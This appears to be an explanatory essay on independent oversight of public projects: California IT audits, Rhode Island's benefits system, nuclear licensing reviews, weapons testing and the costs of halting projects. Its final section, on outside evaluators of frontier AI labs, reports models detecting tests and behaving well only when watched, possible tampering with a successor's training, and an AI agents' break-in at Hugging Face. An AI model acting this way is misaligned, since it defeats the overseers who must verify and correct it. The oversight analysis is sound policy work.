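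The department did not take on the job of comparing costs and benefits. In 2019 it said that this was the sponsoring agency's responsibility and that the agency's leaders had to certify they had done it. In 2020 it added that an agency would not submit a request if it could not justify continuing the project. The California State Auditor expected the department to check the evidence behind the certifications and rated the recommendation only partially implemented. The department's argument holds only if agencies recognise their own hopeless projects, which outside oversight is supposed to help them do.

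### No known suspensions after 2016

Eight years later, the California State Auditor's *California Department of Technology* (2023) reported that the department could not provide evidence that it had suspended or terminated any project since 2016. In November 2022 the department was overseeing 29 projects for 20 agencies, at an estimated cost of $3.7 billion.

A department that chose better projects and corrected them early might never need to suspend one. The auditor therefore examined four projects and found continuing problems in all of them. The department had itself reported that three needed immediate correction, but it could not show that it had required a corrective action plan for any of the four.

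The estimated cost of a new child welfare system had risen from $393 million to $911 million, and its expected completion had moved from September 2017 to July 2025. In January 2023 the department still gave the system the worst rating. FI$Cal, the state's new financial system, had that rating for almost two years, and the department did not intervene.

FI$Cal's ratings improved for a while whenever the department approved a revised plan. The department measures a project against its latest approved plan, so a project that is 18 months late can appear on time as soon as officials approve a new completion date. If the cause of the delay remains, the rating soon falls again. The California State Auditor warned that such revisions could also mislead the public about how far a project had moved from its original cost and schedule.

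The department once gave useful advice too late. In a 2018 oversight report, it recommended that FI$Cal's steering committee consider delaying the system's launch at 64 agencies. It published the report one day after the committee had decided to go ahead, and had not shared its concerns beforehand.

The department disagreed with many of the auditor's conclusions. It said that it worked with agencies early on to avoid punitive measures such as suspension, and that some of its interventions were spoken and left no record. It also reported that 62.5% of the state's projects between 2018 and 2022 had succeeded and none had failed, compared with industry averages of 31% for success and 19% for failure. The auditor replied that the department had not provided these figures during the audit or explained the number, size or complexity of the projects behind them. If "failed" means cancelled, the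 department would report no failures as long as it cancelled no projects.

The California State Auditor thought part of the problem was the department's position in government. The department's director advises the governor, who also runs the executive agencies whose projects the department oversees. The same staff help agencies plan their projects and later judge their progress. Terminating a project could therefore embarrass both the governor's administration and the people who had approved the plan. The department replied that the legislature had deliberately approved this arrangement in 2012.

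As a remedy, the auditor suggested that the legislature create an oversight board or committee, with most members chosen independently of the governor. It would report regularly to the legislature and recommend when to suspend or terminate a project, but the technology department would keep the power to do so. The department would find it harder to do nothing after independent members had told legislators that a project should stop.

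Arizona's technology office had also not used its power to suspend projects, and it often lacked the evidence to justify a suspension. California had years of detailed reports on BreEZe and MyCalPays, so better reporting alone would probably not have led it to act sooner.

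## What happened where money or permission depended on the review?

California's technology department had to decide to stop a project, and it could put off the decision for years by waiting for the next report. When a project needs a licence, the owner has to wait for the regulator's decision instead. US nuclear regulators had this kind of control over two power plants in the early 1980s, and federal law gives the Pentagon's test director a weaker form of it over new weapons. Federal agencies that help pay for state benefit systems control only the money, which was not enough to prevent a bad launch in Rhode Island.

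### Rhode Island launches at its own risk

In 2013 Rhode Island hired the consultancy Deloitte to replace several decades-old computer systems with one called RIBridges, which would handle food aid, Medicaid and other benefits. Rhode Island first planned to launch it by April 2015. By September 2016 the state had amended Deloitte's contract 31 times, and the cost had risen from about $135 million to $364 million, according to Route Fifty's *How Rhode Island consolidated its health infrastructure* (2016).

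Most of the money seems to have been federal. The Public's Radio, a local broadcaster, later put the cost at about $492 million, of which state taxpayers paid $108 million, or 22%. The federal agencies therefore had good reason to watch the project, and state officials had worked with them weekly for more than a year before the launch.

Federal pressure produced one delay. In June 2016 the governor's administration postponed the launch by 60 days because federal officials wanted a fuller pilot, according to the Rhode Island government's later review. The administration had already postponed the launch by a year in early 2015 to give Deloitte time to finish and test the software.

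The Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency responsible for food stamps, still thought Rhode Island was not ready. Government Technology's *Federal Regulators Warned RI Not to Launch United Health Infrastructure Project* quotes two of its letters. In the first, the agency warned of late benefits and more payment errors, and said the state would be launching "at its own risk". In the second, dated 6 September, it called the state's transition plan "inadequate and unacceptable" and warned that the launch would break federal regulations. The state launched the system that month.

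The words "at its own risk" show that the state could switch the system on without the agency's permission, although the agency could threaten to withhold money.

State officials were also hearing better news from the integrator, Deloitte. Before the launch, its reports to the administration showed every major function as "green", according to GoLocalProv's *"I am Sorry" Says Raimondo About Failed UHIP Rollout*. The project also had an IV&V reviewer, CSG Government Solutions, but its *Monthly IV&V Assessment* (2016) for September, the month of the launch, is dated 31 October. Only CSG's earlier reports could have influenced the decision to launch.

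In April 2018, about 19 months after the launch, the Food and Nutrition Service told the state that it could lose $913,830 in food stamp funding, the Associated Press (2018) reported. In what seems to be the same letter, the agency listed more than two dozen problems. The system had wrongly cut off some people's food stamps and paid benefits to households that did not qualify. The agency had warned the state in December 2017, and complained that the state's reply gave no timetable for clearing a backlog of unprocessed documents.

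The threatened penalty was less than 0.2% of what the system had cost, and state officials expected Deloitte to pay it. They had expected the new system to save the state about $15 million in its first financial year. A year's delay could therefore have cost the state about 16 times as much as the penalty, and a state that considered only these two figures would have launched. However, officials in 2016 may have feared something much larger than the penalty, since the federal agencies were paying for most of the project.

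The cost of launching too early is harder to isolate. The Rhode Island Office of the Auditor General's *UHIP/RIBridges and HealthSource RI Project Costs* (2017) reports costs of $407.3 million by the end of April 2017, but that total includes the state's health insurance exchange and all the work before the launch.

### Diablo Canyon loses its licence in eight weeks

On 22 September 1981 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a licence for the first reactor at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California. The licence allowed the owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, to load fuel and test the reactor at up to 5% of full power. Six days later the company reported a mistake in its earthquake calculations.

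Diablo Canyon's two reactors had mirror-image layouts. Engineers had used a drawing of the second reactor to work out how an earthquake would affect equipment on a steel structure in the first reactor's containment building. The company had not yet loaded fuel and agreed to wait. Over the next few weeks it found more errors, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found a weakness in how the company had checked the work of its earthquake design contractors. The commission suspended the licence on 19 November, as its chairman told a House subcommittee (Palladino (1983), in *Diablo Canyon Licensing Concerns*).

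The suspension came 52 days after the company reported the first error. California terminated most of its motor vehicle project 29 months after the first serious warning.

No independent reviewer had found the mistake or asked for the suspension. The regulators had missed it too. In July 1981 a licensing board had approved the company's quality assurance programme, according to a filing by the Joint Intervenors, who opposed the plant in the licensing case. Four months later commission staff reported "serious" weaknesses in that programme (NRC's *Diablo Canyon Unit 1* (1981)).

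The reviewer was brought in after the suspension, as part of the process for lifting it. The suspension order, NRC (1981), required an independent company to check the safety-related work that earthquake design contractors had done before June 1978. In a separate letter the same day, the staff also required checks of other contractors and the utility's own design work before the reactor could exceed 5% power. For each part, the commission wanted a report on what had caused the errors and how they affected the plant, and a schedule for repairs.

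The review affected whether the commission would lift the suspension, because the staff's letter said the company first had to complete the programme satisfactorily. But a good review did not guarantee a licence. Palladino's testimony describes the checks as "necessary, but not necessarily sufficient" for approval.

### Who chose the reviewer

In March 1982, Pacific Gas and Electric proposed its own reviewer, Teledyne Engineering Services. The pollution audits in Gujarat had the same weakness. An NRC memo (Eisenhut, in *Diablo Canyon Design Verification Program*) describes the independent programme as "managed for" the utility by Teledyne. R. L. Cloud Associates, which had written an earlier plan for the review, became one of Teledyne's subcontractors.

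The utility, however, had less freedom than Gujarat's factories because the commission had to approve both the firm and its plan. The order also let the other parties to the licensing case, including the plant's opponents, comment on both. Before the commission accepted the proposal, Teledyne revised it at the staff's request, merging the plans that the utility, Cloud and Teledyne had written and adding items that came up at a commission meeting (Eisenhut (1982), in *Diablo Canyon Design Verification Program*).

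The NRC's staff also ran their own earthquake analyses to compare with the results from Teledyne and the utility. Much like Gujarat's backchecks, these gave a reviewer reason not to be lenient, because the regulator's engineers might analyze the same structure and get a worse result.

### The route back to a licence

The review kept growing, well beyond what the order required. The utility formed a team with the engineering company Bechtel to check the earthquake design of every safety-related structure, system and component. By late 1982 the work had advanced so far that the original split between contracts from before and after 1978 no longer made sense.

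In December the commission replaced it with three decisions. The first would allow the company to load fuel and run cold tests, the second to operate at up to 5% power, and the third to operate at full power. The company had to finish the repairs needed for each step before the commission would decide on it. Even before the first step, the reviewers had to complete enough of the whole programme to make the commission confident that no other serious error remained.

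Under a schedule attached to Palladino's testimony of March 1983, the commission was to decide on the low-power licence that month and on full power in June. He told Congress that the commission would take the time it needed. According to a letter from the Joint Intervenors, it was still inviting comments on 17 August on whether to reissue the licence, so the suspension had lasted at least 21 months. Teledyne did not complete its final report until 10 October (Cooper (1983), in *Independent Design Verification Program Final Report*). In December the staff were still working through issues from their earlier evaluations (NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report* (1983)).

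The long wait gave the utility at Diablo Canyon a strong reason to cooperate, because it could not use the reactor it had built until the review was finished. An unresolved error could keep the plant shut, whereas Oregon's managers could close a risk in their log without fixing it and continue towards the launch.

### Did Midland's overseer have the power to stop work?

In Midland, Michigan, Consumers Power Company was building two reactors on poorly compacted soil. In 1978 it discovered that one of the buildings was sinking. For the most delicate repair, crews dug shafts under one building, filled them with concrete to form piers on firm natural soil, and transferred the building's weight to the piers. The company hired the engineering firm Stone & Webster in September 1982 to monitor this work independently.

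The contract specification in Stone & Webster's *Independent Assessment of Underpinning* (1983) did not give the firm power to order the builders to stop. That power would have made it a rare example of a private reviewer with a deciding role. The firm was to study the designs, check whether the builders followed their procedures, and send weekly reports to the NRC. If it found a defect that the builders and the owner's inspectors had missed, it had to report it to the NRC with a copy to the owner. Under the specification, the firm was not responsible for corrective action.

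The owner's quality department handled the repairs. It sent a formal notice to whoever was responsible for the defect, and Stone & Webster closed its own report once that person gave a satisfactory answer. In the first 90 days of underpinning, Stone & Webster issued five defect reports and closed four.

The builders were slow to install the first two piers. They left the widened bases of the shafts open for about three weeks, then took nearly a month after pouring the concrete to transfer the building's weight. Good practice was to leave a structure without support for as short a time as possible. Stone & Webster recommended working faster and ordering the steel earlier, but its role did not allow it to make the builders wait until the steel arrived. It also found no harmful movement in the building and thought the quality of the work was high, so it may have had no reason to want the work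 stopped.

The firm did have one unusual protection, because the specification let the reviewers decide how long the assessment would last. The owner could not simply end it after the first three months. The reviewers chose to continue because the builders had finished only two of 57 piers.

Stone & Webster's influence grew in 1983, when Consumers Power proposed that it also oversee a programme for completing the rest of the plant. In *Protocol Governing Communications for Stone and Webster Independent Third Party Overviews*, Keppler (1983), head of the NRC's regional office, made approval of that programme conditional on a set of rules for the reviewer. The reviewer had to send drafts to the NRC and Consumers Power at the same time, and the three organisations had to meet in public every month. Consumers Power accepted the rules two weeks later.

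Those rules let Stone & Webster "establish and witness" hold points, which are stages at which construction work must wait for an inspection. If the firm had set one for a weld, for example, the builders would have had to wait for an inspector to look at the weld before covering it with concrete. This was a real power over the timing of work, but a much narrower one than ordering a crew to stop because the work was going badly.

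Stone & Webster's inspection plan came closer to penalizing bad results. The firm would recheck a sample of each batch of work that the owner's inspectors had verified. For a batch of 100 items, it would recheck 50, or only 20 after three good batches. A team that failed three batches in a row would need retraining, and all its work would need inspection until the firm judged it safe to return to sampling. A careful team would therefore move faster, without anyone having to decide whether its mistakes justified a halt.

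By October 1983 Stone & Webster had also given conditional approval to parts of the completion programme and reported that the owner had met the conditions (Stone & Webster's *Overview of the Construction Completion Program* (1983)). If work had to wait for that approval, the firm could delay those parts by withholding it. But when NRC staff approved the firm's proposal in May, they described its job as overseeing the work and keeping the commission informed (Harrison (1983), in *Third Party Construction Implementation Overview for the Midland Plant Construction Completion Program*).

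### Who did stop work at Midland

NRC's *Midland* (1983), a chronology of the project up to July 1983, records several halts. Consumers Power ordered all of them.

| Date | What stopped | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April 1982 | Work by Mergentime, the underpinning subcontractor | It had dug into a 4,160-volt power supply |
| 9 and 10 August 1982 | Work on the soil | A possible breach of a licensing board's order, then a request from the NRC |
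| 24 September 1982 | Work on the soil | An NRC inspection |
| 30 November 1982 | Welding for heating and ventilation | Problems with the testing and approval of welding methods |
| 3 December 1982 | Most safety-related work | The owner's decision, soon after NRC inspectors reported faults in the diesel generator building |

Stone & Webster was on site for the last three but, according to the chronology, requested none of them. Its review at the time covered only the underpinning of one building, not the welding or most of the other work that stopped in December.

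The licensing board's order of April 1982 gave the NRC detailed control over the soil work. Each month the owner had to list its planned activities for the NRC's regional office to review and authorise (NRC (1982)). In December 1982, for example, the NRC allowed work to begin on two piers. The halt that same month affected much more of the plant and lasted longer. In mid-September 1983, more than nine months later, the NRC had still not finished reviewing the owner's plan for completing the work. It had also proposed a $120,000 fine, which probably worried the owner much less than the delay.

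The NRC took some care over the reviewer's independence. Under the specification, Stone & Webster's staff could not own significant amounts of the owner's stock or live with any of the owner's employees. At a public meeting in November 1982, the NRC asked about the firm's other business with the owner. The owner then had the firm list its past jobs and its holdings in the company (Consumers Power Company's *Midland Nuclear Cogeneration Plant*). In January 1984, the firm asked the NRC whether it had broken the rules by hiring an office clerk whose spouse was one of the owner's quality inspectors (Harrison (1984), in *Stone and Webster; Employee Independence Regarding Midland*).

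An independent reviewer can still have too few people. One NRC director who reviewed Stone & Webster's 1983 proposal found the firm competent and independent but worried that its planned team was too small (Taylor (1983), in *Midland Construction Completion Program*).

### Weapons that must wait for a test report

The US military usually builds a new weapon at a low rate at first, while it tests early copies under realistic conditions. Title 10 of the U.S. Code bars a major weapons programme from going beyond that rate until it has completed this operational testing.

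The 2019 edition of the U.S. Code also barred the Pentagon from making its final decision on full production until the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation had reported to the Secretary of Defense and the defence committees of Congress had received the report. The committees had to get the same text as the secretary, who could attach comments but could not change it. Cover Oregon's managers, by contrast, could soften the ratings they sent to federal officials.

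The rule requires the committees to receive the director's report before full production begins, whatever the report's findings. A report that a new missile missed half its targets would satisfy the rule once the committees received it, while full production of a missile that hit every target would have to wait until they had the report.

The delay can still limit the damage. If the military plans to buy 1,000 missiles and builds 100 at the low rate, Congress learns of the fault while 900 are still unbuilt and can refuse to pay for them. The delay helps less if the low rate lasts for years, because the military keeps building missiles in the meantime. Under the 2019 text, if the Pentagon put a weapon into use before the final production decision, the director had to report at that point.

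A 2017 law allows an armed service to answer the director by sending Congress its own report comparing the new weapon with the equipment the service already has (U.S. Code). The comparison is useful to legislators because a disappointing missile may still be better than the old one. But the service can also use its report to soften bad results that it could not edit out of the director's.

### Was it the licence that stopped things?

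| Case | What depended on the review | The reviewer's role | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island | Possibly some federal money | Reporting | A 60-day delay at federal urging, then nothing |
| Diablo Canyon | The return of a suspended licence | Trigger | The whole plant, for at least 21 months |
| Midland | NRC approval of the plan to finish the plant | Reporting, with some features of a trigger role | Most safety-related work, on the owner's orders |
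| Weapons testing | The decision on full production | Trigger, whatever the report says | Full production, until Congress has the report |

At Diablo Canyon, Teledyne's opinion mattered because the commission would not restore the plant's suspended licence without it. The commission had suspended the licence months before the utility proposed Teledyne as reviewer. Teledyne would have had far less influence under the same contract if the utility had been free to load fuel.

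Midland is a less clear case, because the owner gave the stop-work orders under its own contracts. It had its own reasons to stop a subcontractor that had dug into a power supply. But several of the other halts followed NRC inspections or requests, and after December 1982 the owner needed the NRC's agreement to finish the plant. The threat to its licence seems to have been a large part of why it stopped the work.

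The power to refuse permission is not enough if officials give permission too easily. California's technology department could refuse BreEZe more money each time the cost rose, but it approved three increases of more than 50%. The NRC may have been firmer because a reactor accident could have done far more harm than a broken licensing website. It was also under more outside pressure. Diablo Canyon's opponents had a legal right to take part in the licensing case, and a motion they filed in June 1982 led the regulators to reopen the question of quality assurance. Nobody outside the California government had a similar right to contest a BreEZe approval. Congressional committees also questioned the NRC about both plants.

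These cases are also unusually favourable to licensing. The NRC acted after the errors at Diablo Canyon were known, and its licensing process had approved the plant only days before they were found. A licensing system can therefore respond strongly to a known fault and still be poor at finding faults. At both plants, the reviewers mainly helped the NRC decide when it was safe to continue.

Some of this would be difficult to copy for office software. Loading fuel is a single step that a regulator can watch, and until then the reactor cannot have a nuclear accident. Software is often introduced in stages, as BreEZe was with its first ten boards. Engineers can recalculate how a steel beam will behave in an earthquake, but no calculation can show whether caseworkers are ready for a new system.

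The biggest difference is that Rhode Island, unlike a utility that needs a licence to run a reactor, needed no one's permission to run its own computers. A state could change this by passing a law that, for instance, barred a benefits system from moving beyond a pilot until an outside body had confirmed that it paid the right amounts on time. Such a condition would have suited the pilot that federal officials asked for in 2016.

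## When does a power to halt do more harm than good?

An outside body with the power to refuse Rhode Island permission to launch RIBridges might have spared many people late or wrong payments. But such a body could also block a system that would have worked, and the public would lose its benefits. Whether the power does more good than harm depends on how many projects would fail and how well the reviewer can recognise them.

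### A small decision model

This model uses illustrative numbers and excludes money already spent. Finishing the project will cost another C = $60 million, and success would be worth V = $150 million. Finishing a sound project therefore brings a net gain of $90 million, while finishing a doomed one wastes $60 million. The probability that a project is doomed is q.

The reviewer flags a doomed project with probability s = 0.8 and so misses one in five. The reviewer also flags a sound project by mistake with probability f = 0.2. If the state halts every flagged project, its average gain per project, compared with always continuing, is:

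q·s·C − (1 − q)·f·(V − C)

If half of all projects are doomed, correct halts save an average of $24 million per project and false alarms cost $9 million, for a net gain of $15 million. If only one project in ten is doomed, correct halts save $4.8 million and false alarms cost $16.2 million, for a net loss of $11.4 million. The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but in the second about 70% of the flagged projects are sound.

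| What happens after a flag | Gain if half are doomed ($ million) | Gain if one in ten is doomed ($ million) | Share doomed at which the state breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state always halts | 15 | −11.4 | 27% |
| The state halts a quarter of the time | 3.75 | −2.85 | 27% |
| The state always halts, but the reviewer flags less (s = 0.4, f = 0.05) | 9.75 | −1.65 | 16% |
| The state pauses for $10 million and learns whether the project is doomed | 19 | 2.2 | 5% |
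| The state always halts, and failure would also cost outsiders $600 million | 255 | 36.6 | 3% |

If officials heed only a quarter of the flags, the gain and the loss both shrink to a quarter. Authority to halt a project therefore increases both the benefit of good findings and the harm from bad ones. In the model, officials heed flags at random. Advice would work better than this if officials could tell which flags were right, and worse if they ignored the most serious ones because those were the most embarrassing.

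With a pause, a false alarm costs $10 million instead of $90 million, while a correct alarm still saves $50 million. In practice, a pause rarely settles completely whether an alarm is correct, but a trial conversion of old data might reveal a lot.

Harm to outsiders also strengthens the case for halting. If a failed benefits system would cost the public $600 million, a final halt is worthwhile even when only about 3% of projects are doomed. This assumes that halting doesn't itself harm the public, which may be untrue if the old system is breaking down.

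### False alarms and missed failures

The studies by Page and at Virginia Tech didn't measure how often software reviewers raise false alarms. Financial auditors offer a rough comparison, because they must warn investors when they doubt that a company can stay in business. According to earlier research cited in *There's No Place Like Home* (Blay, Moon and Paterson, 2016), these warnings come before only about half of bankruptcies. Only about 10% of companies that receive one file for bankruptcy within a year.

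The second figure is the share of warnings that are false alarms, while f is the share of surviving companies that receive a warning. Suppose 10 companies out of 1,000 fail, and auditors warn about five of them and 45 of the 990 survivors. Then 90% of the warnings are false alarms, but f is below 5%. A company can also survive serious trouble, so not every false alarm is a mistake by the auditor. Still, a state that ended a project on a signal this weak would usually be ending a sound one.

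Asking reviewers to be tougher may not help. Blay and colleagues analysed 22,862 audit reports on financially distressed companies from 2001 to 2011. Auditors outside the four largest firms were more likely to give a company its first warning if auditors in their state had given many such warnings the year before. This produced more false alarms without reducing the number of missed bankruptcies.

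Auditors may hesitate to issue a warning because the warning itself could push a company into bankruptcy. A reviewer who can halt a project by raising a concern has a similar reason for caution.

Grissom and Loeb (2017), in *Assessing Principals' Assessments*, found this kind of softening in schools. They asked principals in a large urban district to rate some of their teachers confidentially, then compared these ratings with the principals' formal evaluations of the same teachers. Districts use such evaluations in decisions about pay and dismissal. Education Week (2017) reported that both sets of ratings were mostly positive, but that principals almost never used the "ineffective" categories in the formal evaluations.

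English juries also responded to the consequences of their decisions. *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts* (Bindler and Hjalmarsson, 2018) found that juries convicted more often once an offence no longer carried the death penalty. In a summary by the American Economic Association, Bindler points out that the punishment is not one of the facts a jury is supposed to consider.

Neither principals nor jurors closely resemble a hired software reviewer, since principals must keep working with their teachers and jurors could send someone to be hanged. But a reviewer who gained the power to halt projects would probably flag fewer doomed projects and fewer sound ones.

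In this model, the power to halt could still be worth having. If half of all projects are doomed, a reviewer who has softened to s = 0.4 and f = 0.05 saves $9.75 million per project, while the original reviewer's advice, heeded a quarter of the time, saves $3.75 million. With f at 0.05, the softened reviewer would have to miss more than 80% of doomed projects before the advice saved more.

### The bill for stopping a contractor

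The model leaves out what a government may owe the integrator after a halt. If every halt cost another $30 million in compensation, the $15 million gain at q = 0.5 would disappear.

The British government faced this problem with e-Borders, a system for checking passengers' details before they reached the border. In 2007 the Home Office hired Raytheon Systems to build it, then terminated the contract in July 2010, claiming the company had missed its milestones. In August 2014 arbitrators ruled that the termination was wrongful and awarded Raytheon £186 million plus interest, about £224 million in all, according to the Home Office's *Home Secretary letter on e-Borders settlement* (2015).

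The High Court set the award aside in early 2015 without finally deciding who was to blame. The government then settled for £150 million and admitted no liability. Part of the payment covered changes to the contract and assets that the Home Office kept, so it wasn't all compensation for the termination. The Home Office also spent £35 million on legal costs, according to the National Audit Office's *E-borders and successor programmes* (2015).

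Outside reviewers rated the e-Borders programme or its successors at serious risk of failure in ten of 13 reviews between 2007 and 2015. But a poor rating doesn't prove that a contractor broke its contract. The Home Office had fixed the price and deadline while leaving the requirements too open, so it and its contractor, Raytheon, disagreed about what Raytheon had promised to build.

A government may still be right to stop a project even if it must pay compensation. The Register (2014) reported the home secretary as saying that continuing with e-Borders would have cost an estimated £97 million more than terminating it, even after the arbitrators' award. That estimate came from the Home Office, which had ended the contract. The National Audit Office found that the department spent another £303 million on successor programmes over four years and in 2015 was still using the old systems that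 e-Borders should have replaced by April 2011.

Even a government that pays no compensation can spend decades in court. In 1991 the US Navy terminated a $4.8 billion contract for the A-12 stealth aircraft and demanded the return of $1.33 billion. The contractors sued to keep that money and claimed more than another $1 billion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government and Contractors Seek to End Long-Running “A-12” Litigation* describes a 23-year dispute with five trials and three appeals. The contractors finally agreed to provide aircraft and services worth $400 million, and the government paid nothing.

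Both disputes concerned a final termination for the contractor's alleged failure. A temporary stop-work order is less risky because it doesn't depend on proving fault.

### Bargaining, candour and blame

An official who can stop work could use the threat to demand extras that the contract doesn't include. An integrator with 100 idle programmers might agree to build a feature for free to get them working again. During e-Borders, Raytheon felt that the requirements kept growing, while the Home Office often found the company's solutions unconvincing. This disagreement doesn't show that officials abused their power, but when requirements are vague, it is hard to tell whether an official is asking for repairs or free work.

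British safety law limits this kind of bargaining. A government inspector can issue a prohibition notice, which bans an activity that risks serious injury. The notice must specify what causes the risk, and the ban applies until the employer remedies it, as the UK Supreme Court explained in *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018). A stop-work order for software could likewise list the faults to be fixed, so that an official couldn't keep the order in force over a new complaint.

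Staff may also hide problems from someone who can stop their project. The California State Auditor found that in February 2015, the agencies running 45 California projects rated 26 of them green, six yellow and only one red, and had filed no current report for the other 12. One agency had described its unemployment insurance project as 99% complete when it had spent only 87% of its development money and would not finish a major part for another six months.

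Fear of a halt may not explain these reports. The technology department rarely used its power, and some agencies were late because they were busy with other problems. But a department that relies on agencies' own accounts could easily halt the most honest agency's project. It is safer to base a halt on tests that the reviewer has run or watched.

A reviewer can also become too attached to a project's success, as California's analysts risked doing when they coached the agencies they oversaw. Replacing reviewers regularly would reduce this risk, but the state would lose their knowledge of the project. California's FI$Cal project had five oversight analysts in 15 months, and one of them wrote that oversight might be less thorough without someone who stayed. A state could instead keep the same reviewer and let an official who hasn't worked with the team decide whether to halt the project.

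The power to halt can also make it unclear who is responsible for a failure. In hazardous industries, many companies formally authorise workers to stop unsafe work. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, note that these policies often also oblige workers to stop, which lets the company hold them accountable after an accident. Project managers could similarly blame a reviewer for letting a bad project continue. California avoids some of this confusion by keeping the sponsoring agency responsible for managing the project and making it work, even though the technology department can halt it.

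### When workers actually stop

Few researchers have studied how workers decide to stop. In a three-month study of a water utility by Havinga and colleagues, the lead researcher accompanied six repair crews on their shifts. The crews stopped work often. Operators working alone passed almost half their jobs, in whole or in part, to another crew, and nobody asked them to justify it. They saw this as a way to get the job done with the right equipment or enough people, not as a safety decision.

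Written checklists rarely made the crews stop work. The researcher saw this happen only once, when a job turned out to be inside a rail corridor and needed a rail observer. The crews thought some other checklist items were impossible for anyone to follow, so handing the job to another crew would not have helped.

Earlier focus groups gave more support to written rules. According to Havinga and colleagues, workers in those groups could cite a procedure or a stop-work policy as their reason for stopping. *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018), the study that ran the groups, also found that stopping depends on the circumstances as well as on a worker's willingness. A written rule may help a reviewer defend a halt, but only if stopping would let someone fix the problem.

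The water crews were more reluctant to stop when a repair was urgent and no other crew was free. Most large software projects are in that position, because a state seldom has a second integrator ready to take over. Officials may therefore find it easier to order a halt if the old system can keep running or the agency has already planned a smaller replacement. However, this evidence comes from one utility, and handing over a leaking pipe costs far less than stopping a $100 million project.

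### Graded measures, time limits and appeals

Given the model's costs, ending a flagged project is worthwhile only if the chance that it is doomed exceeds 60%, while pausing it is worthwhile above about 17%. No reviewer can estimate the chance that precisely, so a written rule would have to rely on what officials can observe. The rule might, for example, require a pause after two failed tests of converted data, and require officials to consider termination if a third test fails after repairs.

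The evidence from schools and juries also supports starting with milder measures. A reviewer may be more willing to report a fault if the first consequence is an order to repair it.

A pause needs a time limit because its cost can grow until it outweighs the benefit. If one project in ten is doomed and every flag triggers a pause costing $10 million, the average gain is $2.2 million per project. If each pause lasts long enough to cost $20 million, the average result is a loss of $0.4 million per project. The 90-day limit in the federal stop-work clause guards against this.

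An appeal can correct a halt that seemed reasonable at the time. In April 2013 British inspectors visited a North Sea installation operated by Chevron, decided that corrosion had made the stairs and walkways to its helicopter deck unsafe, and issued a prohibition notice. Chevron appealed, removed the metal and had it tested. All of it was strong enough except one panel that an inspector had damaged with a fire axe while checking for corrosion.

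The UK Supreme Court ruled that a tribunal could use the later tests to cancel the notice, even though the inspector had been fully justified in issuing it. Lady Black, who wrote the judgment, argued that inspectors might be less hesitant to act if an appeal could correct their mistakes. She offered no measurements, but her argument fits the evidence that people hesitate to make decisions with severe consequences.

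Under the same law, an employer has 21 days to appeal. An appeal automatically suspends an improvement notice, which orders an employer to fix a breach of safety law by a deadline, but a prohibition notice stays in force unless the tribunal suspends it. A government could similarly keep a ban on launching a benefits system in force during an appeal, while letting programmers continue work that can't yet hurt anyone.

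Chevron's case also shows two weaknesses to avoid. An inspector cannot withdraw a prohibition notice that took effect immediately, even if new evidence convinces them that there was no danger, so the employer has to appeal. The expert's report on the metal was dated March 2014, 11 months after the inspection, and the dispute over whether the tribunal could consider it lasted until February 2018. A technology project could run out of money in that time, so appeals would need a deadline for the decision as well as for filing.

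## What can outside evaluators of frontier AI developers see and publish?

The British inspector who banned the use of Chevron's stairs could examine the corroded metal directly, but an outside evaluator of a frontier developer needs the company's permission to see anything that matters. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out new terms for such access in October 2026, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did so in November. Both promised to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with continuing access to its systems and staff.

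### The case for access during training

While training a model, a developer saves copies of it, called checkpoints. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test checkpoints before release. For GPT-5, outside teams examined whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers or help with cyberattacks.

Apollo Research tests models for covert disobedience and has done many such assessments for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In February 2026 it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released anyway. *Scheming research*, Apollo's list of its work, records the refusal but gives no reason for it.

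Outside evaluators often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before the public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company's own staff may use a model long before the public can, and a model with unintended goals could tamper with the training of its successor during that time. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testing the model alone cannot reveal those procedures.

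Models also increasingly detect when someone is testing them. A model that behaves well in a test may have learned to be safe, or it may only have learned to detect tests and behave well during them. An evaluator with access to earlier checkpoints and training records could look for when the behaviour changed and what the company was rewarding at the time.

Apollo's main example is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. Testing a finished model could not have caught the break-in because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the argument, but the point about timing is hard to dispute.

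*Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for judging how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest covers audits of particular systems over a limited time. Access and duration increase up to the highest level, which requires continuous checks that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. A short test of a final checkpoint belongs near the bottom. An embedded evaluator could move a company up the scale, but the company would remain far from the top as long as it decides which records and employees the evaluator sees.

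### What earlier reviews changed

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has reviewed both companies. In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone, but accepted it because of what had emerged since the model's release, including the results of METR's own tests.

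The review therefore came too late to affect the release, about three months after Apollo's refusal. METR expected the review to lead to a corrected report. It published both the original review and an updated one that accounted for the planned corrections, so readers could see what had been wrong at first.

METR gave companies more control over another study, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating developer let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working out an answer. The developers also described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each developer a private report, and the developer then approved which non-public information could appear in the public version. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company was about to release anything.

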